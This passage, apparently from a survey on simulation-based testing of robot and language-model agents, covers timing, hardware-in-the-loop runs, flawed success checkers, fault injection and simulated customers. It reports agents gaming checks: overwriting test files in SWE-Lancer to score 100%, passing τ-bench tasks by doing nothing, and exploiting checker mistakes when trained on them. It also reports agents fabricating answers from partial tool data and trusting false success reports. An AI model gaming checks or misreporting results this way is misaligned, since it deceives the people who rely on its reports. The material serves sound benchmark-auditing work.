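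A simulator can pause while the agent thinks and still account for the time it took. The method in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) times each decision, then keeps the car's previous controls for that many simulation steps. At 20 steps per second, a decision that takes 0.8 s keeps the previous controls in place for 16 steps. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, also advance the simulator by the thinking time, but their agent stands still during those steps. That suits a robot that stops between moves but would be wrong for a moving car.

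Ignoring thinking time is reasonable if the test measures only the quality of decisions. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing language-model agents, has an "instant" mode that counts every action as one second, however long the model took. Training can also work better in a paused simulator. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), an agent trained in a paused racing game beat the best human drivers in 69.3% of its laps when the game ran live. An agent trained live beat them in only 7.45%. The first agent lost little performance when it switched to live racing, so pausing does not always hide a failure.

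### Software or hardware in the loop

How much of the deployed system to include depends on which faults the team needs to find.

| Test | What runs | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure software simulation | The agent's code and a simulated world, on a simulated clock | Races and stale observations, if phases have realistic durations | Little per run, but someone must supply the durations |
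| Software in the loop | The complete deployed software, with virtual sensors and motors | Faults between programs, such as incompatible versions | More setup and computing, and the processor is still the wrong one |
| Hardware in the loop | The deployed software on its own computer, with simulated sensor data | Actual computing delays, memory limits and overheating | The deployed hardware, and runs no faster than real time |

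Panerati and colleagues' drone software supports the last two. They build the drone's programs from the same build file for simulation and flight, and the simulated camera sends its images through the same video software as a real one. On a mobile workstation, one simulated drone with a camera and a laser scanner ran at about 10 times real speed, and six ran at 1.7 times. To reach these speeds, they simplified the sensors, for example by running the simulated scanner at 4 Hz instead of the real scanner's 10 Hz.

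Running the simulation faster than real time distorts computing delays. At ten times real speed, a calculation that takes 40 ms on the workstation takes 400 ms of simulated time, or none if the simulator pauses until it finishes, and neither figure is the delay on the drone.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can measure that delay. *Air Learning* (2019) ran the same drone controllers on a powerful desktop and on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that stood in for the one on board. In a space without obstacles, a decision took 11 ms on the desktop and 396 ms on the Pi.

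| Simulated environment | Success on the desktop | Success on the Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 91% | 80% |
| Fixed obstacles | 84% | 71% |
| Moving obstacles | 61% | 55% |

Successful flights also took longer with the Pi. Without obstacles, they averaged 37 seconds, compared with 25 with the desktop, because the drone drifted off course, probably due to stale sensor data. To check this, the researchers slowed the desktop's decisions to 300 ms in the environment with fixed obstacles. The flight time rose from 24 to 48 seconds, and the path became similar to the Pi's. However, the simulated world ran at twice real speed, so a delay of 396 ms lasted about 0.8 s in simulated time. The experiment may therefore overstate the loss of performance on a real drone.

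*Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles* (2019) points out that the simulation must keep pace with the hardware in real time. A 25-minute mission therefore takes 25 minutes to simulate, compared with 75 seconds at 20 times real speed. Testing several drones requires several onboard computers. Panerati and colleagues also let developers connect these computers through the actual radios, which adds interference and lost messages. None of this hardware corrects the simulated physics, so a simulated gripper that attaches boxes from 3 cm away will still do so when the agent runs on the robot's own computer.

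A team can run fewer tests on the hardware by measuring its delays and reusing them in software. *Air Learning* recorded 1,000 decisions on the Pi, then trained a new controller on the desktop with delays drawn at random from those measurements. The difference in flight time between the two computers fell from 38% to less than 0.5%. The drone's speed had also been limited to suit the slower decisions, so the delays may not account for the whole improvement. Such measurements could also replace the assumed durations in a phase-level test, which can then run hundreds of times without the hardware. The measurements need to include the slowest decisions, and the team has to repeat them whenever the agent's model or onboard computer changes.

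## Auditing how success is scored

A simulator can model every action correctly, with realistic timing, and still pass a failed run if the success checker misjudges the result. In robot benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks for comparing agents, the checker is usually a short handwritten function for each task. It tests quantities such as object positions and gripper settings against a list of conditions. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a run ends as a pass as soon as all the conditions hold at once, and as a failure if that never happens before the time limit.

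One task in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark is to place an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. The checker passes a run if the mouse is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received an "open" command. It doesn't check the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand. RoboTwin 2.0 validates its test scenes by keeping only those in which a scripted expert, a program written to do the task as intended, passes the checker. But the expert lowers the mouse onto the stand and lets go, so its passing doesn't show whether the checker would also pass a failed placement.

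That pass shows only that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. Learned agents also stop halfway or do the task differently, and the expert's runs don't test how the checker scores those attempts. One possible error is a phantom success, a run that the checker passes although the robot did not carry out the instruction, even inside the simulator. For example, a robot told to shake a bottle passes if it lifts the bottle 3 cm and holds it still. The opposite error is a rejected valid run, which Song and colleagues call a "silent failure". A robot told to pick up two bottles, one with each arm, can do exactly that and still fail because the checker also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table.

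A phantom success is a scoring error regardless of how a real robot would behave. It is also likely to become a false clearance, because a robot that didn't shake the simulated bottle will probably not shake a real one.

### Looking for states the expert never reaches

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, a tool that uses a language model to search for both errors. It works in four stages.

1. **Read.** The model writes down what the instruction requires, without using the checker's conditions. Separately, it writes down what the checker's code accepts.
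2. **Guess.** It compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four states that the checker would misjudge. For each, it predicts the verdict and names the line of code responsible.
3. **Stage.** It writes a short program that produces the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible.
4. **Review.** A separate vision-language model looks at pictures from several cameras, along with the instruction and the verdict but not the code, and decides whether the checker was wrong. It also discards states that exist only because the program teleported an object into place.

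For the mouse, one guess was that the checker would pass a run even if the program sent the gripper's open command too early. The staged program grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand and sent the command. One physics step later, the checker returned success and the run ended, with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

SimAudit proposed 568 candidate states for 142 tasks in three benchmarks. The checker gave the predicted verdict for 183 of those states. The review rejected about two-thirds of the 183, and removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks.

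| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Rejected valid runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

Defects in checkers can make scores too high or too low. Nearly all of RoboCasa365's defects give undeserved credit, while most of RoboDojo's withhold credit the robot earned.

Two people independently examined all 61 defects and confirmed every one. They also checked 50 of the candidates that the review had rejected and found no real defects. The reported defects are therefore probably genuine, but there may be many more, because SimAudit cannot find an error that the model did not guess. An audit cost $0.78 in model fees per task, or about $111 for all 142, so a team can afford to repeat it whenever someone edits a checker.

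### Five causes

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Defects | What is wrong with the checker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | It omits something the instruction requires | It passes a robot that lifts the bottle but never shakes it |
| Proxy signal | 16 | It reads an indirect sign of what it should measure | It passes the mouse held 21 cm above the stand, because the gripper has received an open command |
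| Unstated requirement | 15 | It requires something the instruction does not mention | It rejects a digit 8 that is upside down, although it looks the same |
| Loose geometry | 10 | Its target region or tolerance is too large | It counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup |
| Transient success | 3 | It accepts a state that does not last | It passes a stack of three blocks that is already toppling |

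A proxy signal is the only cause that can produce either a false success or a false failure. RoboTwin 2.0 treats a gripper as open if the last command was above 0.8 on its scale. Commands arrive before the fingers move, so the checker can pass a run while the gripper still holds the object. The checker also never passes a run in which the agent sets a cup on its coaster and withdraws the arm but leaves the command at 0.7.

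Ten of the RoboTwin 2.0 defects were runs that passed while the object was still in the gripper. When the researchers let these runs continue with the open command in force, every object ended up in the right place, so the passes were only slightly early. But an agent that would never have let go would also pass without finishing the task, and its recorded run would look the same because the recording ends before the point of release.

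Unstated requirements also occur outside these three benchmarks. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenRUA's failed runs. OpenRUA is a system in which a language model writes robot programs. About a quarter of the failures involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

### How far the scores move

SimAudit constructs its states deliberately, so the audit alone does not show how often real agents reach them. To find out, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same runs with the old and new versions. The agents were publicly released robot policies, which are trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

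Five policies ran on all 50 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. Between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's runs changed verdict, and success rates fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. For the policy π0.5, about one in ten of the original passes was a phantom success. On RoboCasa365, success rates fell by 1.5 to 3.8 points for four policies and did not change for two. On RoboDojo, success rates rose for all six policies. VPP gained the most, rising from 30.0% to 39.1%, with 9.1% of its runs changing verdict.

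On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the researchers re-scored only the tasks in which they had already found a defect, 13 and 11 respectively. VPP's 9.1% gain on RoboDojo comes from ten of the 110 runs on those tasks, so the change across all of RoboDojo would presumably be smaller. The RoboTwin 2.0 figures cover every task.

The policies also kept the same rank order on all three benchmarks, so anyone using the averages only to compare policies would have reached the same conclusion with the repaired checkers. But scores on single tasks could be badly wrong. On a bell-pressing task, the repaired checker lowered the policy X-VLA's success rate from 95% to 20% and rejected all of π0.5's successes, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. The failing policies had stopped their grippers above the bell, and the original checker had accepted a contact that the simulator reported across an air gap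 of up to 2 cm. On another task, the original checker gave the policy Evo-1 no credit for putting a stapler on a pad because the stapler was a few degrees off an angle that the instruction didn't specify. The repaired checker passed most of those runs.

The known defects shift a published RoboTwin 2.0 average by a few points, but they can make the score for a single task almost meaningless. A company that needs a robot to press buttons should care much more about the bell task than about the average.

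### Errors around the checker

*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that make a robot policy run faster by approximating its calculations. On some tasks the faster version scored higher than the original, which was suspicious because approximation adds no new ability. This led the researchers to audit the results manually. They plotted the recorded paths of the objects against the region in which the checker declares success, and watched videos only where a plot looked wrong. Recording video of every run would have made the tests take 85% longer on one of their machines.

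In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. In some runs, a faster version of the policy knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that counted as success. The researchers added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin just before the bottle entered. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the faster version's dropped from 28% to 22%.

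The audit of seven benchmarks found 22 bugs and four design limitations. Nine of the bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the checker. Six affect how a run starts. In LIBERO-PRO, for example, the instruction was to turn a stove on while the checker required it to be off, because the software had taken the instruction from an outdated file name. Correcting this type of error raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% on one group of tasks. In a RoboCasa task, the robot had to move drinkware from one counter to another, but both could be the same counter, in which case the run passed before the robot moved. After this bug was fixed, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%.

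The other seven bugs make results hard to reproduce. LIBERO did not specify which version of its physics engine to install, and different versions rendered slightly different images. Changing the version raised π0.5's success rate from 62% to 88% on a task that involved picking up a bowl.

Unlike Song and colleagues, Chen and colleagues saw rankings reverse. When the task was to place a shoe on a mat, the original policy scored 65% against a faster version's 68%, but led 74% to 69% once the checker accepted a toe pointing either way. They were comparing near-copies of one policy on single tasks, where a few points decide the order. Some of their reversals are too small to mean much. The correction to LIBERO-PRO moved the original policy from last place to first, but the four versions were within 0.2 points of each other before it and within 1 point afterwards. Teams need a more accurate checker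 to detect smaller differences.

Chen and colleagues submitted their fixes to the benchmarks as proposed code changes, and Song and colleagues released their repaired checkers. Neither step corrects scores already published in other papers. Anyone comparing a new result with an old one needs to know which version of the checker scored each.

### Letting a model judge the recording

Instead of writing rules, a team can show a vision-language model a recording of a simulated or real robot and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above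 0.60 on assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on fine contact between parts.

A judge like that understates the difference between agents. Suppose it correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. An agent that really succeeds in 95% of its runs will score about 74%, and one that succeeds in 90% will score about 72%, so a five-point gap shrinks to less than three.

The scoring errors may also be biased towards success. The researchers read the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it often identified what was unclear and then passed the attempt anyway. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. This was an informal reading of a small share of one model's errors, so the pattern may not apply to other models.

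Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. In one set, RoboFAC-7B, one of these specialized models, classified all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored nearly as well.

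For this reason, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, recommends reporting wrong passes and wrong failures separately, with the number of labelled runs behind each. It also notes that an accuracy figure holds only for the kind of recording it came from. One judge's accuracy differed by eight points between real video and model-generated video of the same tasks.

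Navasardyan and colleagues raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797 simply by cropping the picture to the area that decides the outcome. The cropping corrected 223 wrong judgments but also turned 160 correct ones into wrong ones. SimAudit's review stage also relies on a model of this kind, so it matters that two people confirmed the defects it reported.

### Software agents that pass by doing nothing

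Checkers for language-model agents have similar faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates outcome validity (a pass shows that the task was done) from task validity (an agent can do the task only if it has the ability under test). They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found seven with flaws in outcome validity and seven with flaws in task validity.

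In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from the customers of an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty responses passes every one of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. The checker examines the final state of the database, which is the same whether the agent did nothing or looked up the booking, applied the rule and refused. To distinguish the two, the checker would also have to test what the agent told the customer.

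Scoring errors in software benchmarks have the same causes that Song and colleagues found in robot checkers. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can attack vulnerable websites, in one case by making a database pause. The checker searched the database log for the word "SLEEP", which appears there even if the command never runs. This proxy signal inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points until Zhu and colleagues corrected it. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything, even though the files were in a password-protected archive. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, errors lowered scores instead. Changes to websites after its release broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points.

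### Writing a checker and testing it

The agent's own report is the easiest evidence of success to collect, but it should never decide the verdict, because it comes from the same beliefs that guided the agent's actions. The arm in the constructed example missed the box but would still report a delivery. Likewise, a language-model agent that misreads a web page can choose the wrong action and then, because of the same misreading, describe the result wrongly. The report is still worth recording next to the verdict, because operators may have no other evidence once the agent is deployed.

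A sound checker for the arm's task of moving a box from a table to a shelf could be built as follows. The first three steps are those Song and colleagues used for their repairs, in the same order.

1. **Measure the physical state.** The checker should read the forces between the fingers and the box, not the gripper command. If the fingers exert no force on the box, the arm has released it.
2. **Match the conditions to the instruction.** The box must rest on the shelf, and the arm must have let go. If it also has to stand upright, the instruction should say so. The checker should also confirm that the arm has not knocked other boxes off, as Zhu and colleagues recommend checking parts of the state that the task should leave alone.
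3. **Require success to persist.** Song and colleagues count a pass only after the conditions have held for one second, which is long enough to expose a toppling stack. A slowly sliding box may need longer.
4. **Test incomplete runs and valid alternatives.** The checker should reject an agent that does nothing, one that stops with the box held over the shelf and one that leaves it balanced on the edge. It should accept a box at the far end of the shelf or turned sideways.
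5. **Vary the tolerances.** In a scanning task, Chen and colleagues found that the original policy trailed a faster version by five points when the allowed sideways error was 25 mm, and led it by eight points at 50 mm. If the ranking depends on a number that the instruction never mentions, the team should report results for several values.
6. **Keep the checker out of the agent's reach.** The team should fix the success condition before the run and store the checker where the agent can neither read nor change it.

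Repairs to a checker need testing too, because a stricter checker can start rejecting good runs. Song and colleagues confirmed that their repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 expert runs. They also turned the states that had exposed the 61 defects into permanent tests.

An agent trained with the checker's verdict as its reward can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, as the navigation agents learned to slide along walls. A checking error that is rare in ordinary runs can then become common. Wan and colleagues suggest giving the runs that the training checker passed to other checkers not used in training, and reporting the share they reject.

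### A correct checker in the wrong physics

None of these steps corrects errors in the simulated world that the checker reads. In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot strikes a block with a hammer that weighs 1 g, about as much as a paper clip. Chen and colleagues raised the weight to a realistic 600 g without changing the scoring rule, and the original policy's success rate fell from 79% to 27%, though the checker could have scored every run correctly at both weights.

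Part of that fall may have occurred because the policy was trained with the light hammer. In a task with a fan, success was 38% at the corrected weight and rose to 53% after the researchers trained the policy with the heavier fan. The 27% is therefore not an estimate of how the policy would do with a real hammer, although the 79% was a correct count of successes with an unrealistically light one.

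## Injecting failures and false reports of success

A simulated pass may give no evidence that the agent's recovery branches work, even if the simulator has accurate actions, realistic timing and a sound success checker. Many simulators never produce the failures that trigger these branches, and a simulator that produces them at a realistic rate may still produce too few to test the branches.

Suppose a gripper loses its connection to the controller in 0.2% of runs. In 300 ordinary runs, a team has only about a 45% chance (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) of seeing the fault. It would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance, and even then would expect to see the fault only three times.

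Fault injection means deliberately making actions, sensors or tools fail during a test, so that the fault occurs in every run. A small program between the agent and the simulator passes most commands and replies through unchanged. At a chosen call, it blocks the action, changes the reply, or does both.

| Injected fault | What happens in the simulated world | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
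| Announced failure | The action does not take place | An error, or no reply before the timeout |
| False report of success | The action does not take place, or stops partway | "Done" |
| Corrupted reading | Nothing unusual | A plausible but wrong value |

### When the reply is wrong

When a test injects a failure and reports it, the report triggers the agent's recovery branch, and the test shows whether that branch works. If the agent is falsely told "done" instead, nothing triggers the branch, and the agent has to discover the failure by checking the outcome. So if the test blocks the arm's pick-up in the constructed example, the simulator must keep showing the box on the table, or even a careful agent could not pass.

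He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *SSCBench* on language-model agents that change airline reservations. Their program blocked the change but still returned a success message. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the message, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never read the unchanged reservation. In another 27, it read the reservation only after relying on the message, and in the remaining 17, it had already read it. Most of the failures therefore came from not checking the reservation first, which needs a different fix from ignoring evidence the agent has already seen.

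Results varied widely by model. gpt-5.6-luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and was wrong once, while deepseek-v4-pro never read it and was wrong in all 30. Results also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again, the number that relied on the false message rose from 76 to 115 out of 115. A test environment that contains such a cue can make agents look more careful than they will be on a system without it.

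Agents can also miss corrupted readings. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents averaged at least 8.6 out of 10 on every type of tool-execution fault, but no more than 5.2 on any type of data-quality fault.

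Agents can be more likely to fabricate an answer when a tool returns incomplete data than when it returns none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on real files and databases. When a tool returned partial data as a success, 38.3% of runs ended with a fabricated answer, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

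Telling the agent to check its results may not be enough. Kraishan added that instruction for two models, and their detection of wrong values hardly changed. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that combines a stronger language model with code comparing the agent's answer to the tool outputs. The monitor lowered the share of fabricated answers across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%. A check in code also has to cover every expected effect of an action. In an example from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), checking only that an invoice record exists will miss an invoice with the wrong amount.

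An agent can learn not to check whether its actions succeeded. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes agents that write down lessons from earlier tasks. In a simulated file system, one lesson was to trust explicit success messages and skip further verification, because checking wasted steps. The paper presents this as a useful memory, and it may well be one in that simulator. On a system whose success messages are sometimes false, an agent that followed the lesson would lose its only way of noticing the false ones. Including a few false reports in the tasks an agent learns from would give it a reason to keep checking.

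### Robot agents with and without faults

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) injected both announced failures and false reports of success into tests of robot agents. In its agent, a language model chooses a skill, such as navigating to an object or photographing it, and a behaviour tree carries it out. The tree arranges the robot's conditions and actions in branches that a program re-evaluates at short, regular intervals. Conditions called guards can stop the skill at any moment without waiting for the model. The tree then reports which guard or step failed, so the model can try something else.

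Most of the tests ran in text, without images or physics. A program tracked the robot's position and what it could see, and responded to each skill call in text. The 161 tasks included photographing a particular stool and pressing three panels to open a safe. The injected faults fell into six groups: lost or wrong position, failed movement, blocked routes, wrong viewpoints, incomplete button presses and failed photographs. In a wrong-viewpoint fault, for example, the robot reports that it has arrived but is standing in the wrong place.

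The researchers ran each agent on the same tasks with and without faults, keeping its settings the same. They compared BT-Agent with ReAct, a simpler design in which the model writes out its reasoning and then a text command. Both agents used the same skills and guards.

| Model size (parameters) | BT-Agent, no faults | BT-Agent, faults | ReAct, no faults | ReAct, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 51.6% | 42.2% | 41.4% | 34.8% |
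| 9 billion | 54.7% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| 27 billion | 62.9% | 56.7% | 62.9% | 54.9% |

With a 27-billion-parameter model, the two designs tied without faults, and BT-Agent led by 1.8 percentage points with them. Hübel and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary success rates can hide differences in how agents handle failure. That is plausible, but the lead amounts to only about nine runs out of 483, and with a 4-billion-parameter model the faults narrowed BT-Agent's lead. Even with a 122-billion-parameter model, faults lowered BT-Agent's success rate from 67.7% to 59.2%.

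In one pair of runs on a breakfast task, both designs succeeded when no faults were injected. When the researchers blocked the route, BT-Agent moved to another viewpoint and finished, while ReAct retried the blocked approach, later repeated failed photographs and ran out of steps. The published success rates combine all the faults, so they don't show how often either design noticed a false report.

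Repeating 39 tasks in Habitat, a higher-fidelity simulator, revealed failures that the text tests had missed. In Habitat, the robot had to recognise objects in images and move through a simulated home. Of 293 runs that passed in text, only 168 also passed in Habitat. In one task, two of the robot's skills gave conflicting results about whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the robot's attempts to photograph the wallet kept failing. Failures in Habitat also helped the researchers choose which faults to inject into the text tests, which ran about 11 times as many episodes per hour.

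On a real four-legged robot, BT-Agent with the 9-billion-parameter model completed 11 of 15 trials. The researchers injected faults there too, including false low-battery readings and timeouts. Across nine interruptions during movement, the guards cut the commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 ms. After an operator interruption or a timeout, the model took more than three seconds to choose its next action.

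### Disturbing more than the actions

Faults can enter through any of the four elements that Liu and colleagues compare between a simulator and the real system. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 types of disturbance, built around these elements, to 199 short tool-calling tasks. It tests 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Element disturbed | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
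|---|---|---|
| Observations | The user's request contains typing errors | Less than 5 points |
| Actions | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | A costlier tool has a name that suggests it is cheap | About 40 points |
| Transitions | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |

The reward disturbances change the names and descriptions from which an agent judges a tool's cost or speed, but not the scoring. Larger models were not reliably better. The transition faults lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by 37.7. All six types of transition fault are visible errors, so these results do not show whether the models would catch a false report of success.

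Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation, which trains an agent under many different conditions so that it is less likely to meet unfamiliar ones in deployment. Robot developers, for example, vary friction, mass and lighting. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with disturbed observations, actions and rewards. Compared with the same model trained on clean tasks, its drop from reward disturbances was smaller, at 33.1 points instead of 45.0, but its drop from action disturbances was about the same.

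The drop from transition errors shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the training contained no transition errors. The researchers attribute this to greater persistence. Before this training, the model failed 808 of the tests with transition errors, giving up in 380 of them. Afterwards, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240, but its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. Whether that is an improvement depends on the tool, because a wrong second call to a live payment service can do more harm than giving up.

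### Choosing the action, the step and the duration

A team should first inject faults into the actions that have recovery branches and those whose unnoticed failure would do the most harm. A fault occurs only if the agent performs the targeted action. For two faults, Kraishan chose the target tool from each task's reference solution, but the faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of trials because the agents often approached the task another way. A fault can also occur without changing anything, as in 84 of the 307 runs in which Kaynar and colleagues injected partial data, for instance because the query had returned a single row and there was nothing to cut.

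The step at which a failure is injected matters because an agent that fails late has more completed work to protect or undo. If the arm drops its third box, it has to recover without disturbing the two already on the shelf. Zhou and colleagues always disturbed the first call, which makes models easy to compare but doesn't test late failures.

A single failure tests whether the agent tries again, while a persistent one tests whether it eventually stops and either finds another route or reports that it cannot finish. A robot arm that would retry forever at the same wrong spot passes the first test if its second grasp succeeds, so only a persistent fault exposes the bug. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates the two kinds of fault by blocking some tools for a whole run and limiting random failures on any other tool to two in a row. For an agent with 20 actions, testing each action with announced failures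 and false reports of success, early and late, once and persistently, takes 160 runs before any repetition.

Each run with an injected fault needs a fault-free run for comparison, and one may not be enough. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run. Without the fault-free comparison, differences that were mostly ordinary variation could have been blamed on the timeouts. The injection program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) can pass every call through unchanged, which provides a fault-free control. It also uses fixed random seeds and records each injection.

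### Counting the branches that ran

Coverage of recovery branches is the share of branches that ran at least once during testing. Testers should calculate it from the agent's execution log rather than the list of planned faults. Suppose a team plans to make the arm drop a box in each of 200 runs. The drop occurs in 160 runs, the recovery branch starts in 120, and the arm recovers the box in 90. The branch works in 75% of the runs in which it starts, but the arm recovers the box after only 56% of the drops. In the 40 runs where the box dropped but the branch did not start, the agent did not detect the drop, so repairing the branch would not help.

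Starting a branch once is also weak evidence that it works. A branch may handle a dropped box but fail if the box lands out of reach. The team should therefore count the different conditions under which each branch started and finished. This is fairly easy with a behaviour tree because its log identifies each branch. A language-model agent usually has no written list of branches, so the team can instead count combinations of tool and fault, such as "payment service, expired card".

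### Why these pass rates are not forecasts

When testers inject faults, they guess what will go wrong and choose how often it happens. *Bench2Robust* disturbs about 40% of calls to tools that it has not blocked. If a fault occurs in 0.2% of real runs and the agent recovers from half of them, the fault will spoil 0.1% of real runs but 50% of the runs in which it is injected. Calculating the real failure rate from the injected one requires knowing how often the fault occurs in real runs, which injection can't measure. Zhou and colleagues tied each of their disturbances to a bug report or a published study, which shows that such faults happen but not how often.

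The recovery rate may be too high, because the recovery branch also runs in the simulator. In the constructed example, the arm's second attempt after an injected grasp failure succeeds automatically if the gripper is within 3 cm of the box, but on a real arm, a box that slipped once may well slip again.

Fault injection tests only the faults that someone thought to include. In one of the real-robot trials, BT-Agent found and photographed the right clock display but misread its small faces and reported the wrong time. None of the six fault groups in the text tests includes the robot misreading a photograph it successfully took, so more injected runs would not have revealed this failure.

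## Testing language-model agents with simulated users and tools

To test an agent that serves customers, a team also needs a customer who asks for something, answers questions and reacts when the agent makes a mistake. Hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. If that model behaves unlike real customers, the agent can pass in simulation and fail with real ones, even if every tool works correctly.

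τ-bench, the benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, tests agents this way. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, have since replaced its simulated customers with people. A τ-bench run has three parts.

1. A language model plays the customer. Its instructions give it a goal and some constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
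2. The agent talks to this customer and calls tools that read and change a database of orders or reservations. The tools are ordinary code, and the agent has to follow the company's written rules.
3. A checker compares the final database with the single expected result. It also searches the agent's messages for any information that the customer requested.

In some tests, a language model simulates both the user and the tools, inventing a plausible reply to each tool call. The simulated user and the simulated tools can each make the test easier or harder than real service.

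| Part | Too easy | Too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer | Gives every detail in the first message and never loses patience | Forgets its role and introduces itself as a customer service agent |
| Tools played by a model | Report success for a call that should fail | Reject a valid call for an invented reason |
| Checker | Passes an agent that did nothing | Fails an agent that solved the problem in an unexpected way |

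Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors in the tasks, the simulation and the scoring compound. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity to the tasks, 20% to the simulation and 25% to the scoring, it keeps at most about 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb. The formula also ignores the direction of errors, which can partly cancel out when an easy simulated customer raises the score and an overly strict checker lowers it.

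Simulated customers may need tools of their own. In *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), they can click through a website or call stand-in tools, whose error messages match those of the real interface. A simulated student might, for instance, try to move an exam less than an hour before it starts. *VISTA* also uses a language model to score whether each message fits the customer's assigned profile and goal. This catches a simulated customer that departs from its instructions, but one that follows them can still behave unlike a person.

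### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri and colleagues first used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success rate |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

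The agent was the same in every row, but its success rate varied by almost 9 percentage points. Two teams that used different simulated customers could easily mistake this for a difference between their agents. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 raised the score because it was more capable or because it had seen the tasks during training.

They then chose 18 tasks to try with people. They had already run each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they took three tasks from each level of success, from no successful runs to five. This selection set the success rate with simulated customers at 50%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of the tasks, with about 40 people in most groups.

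The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants, so the two averages differ by only about five points. But larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the average.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderately difficult | 60% | 39.0% |

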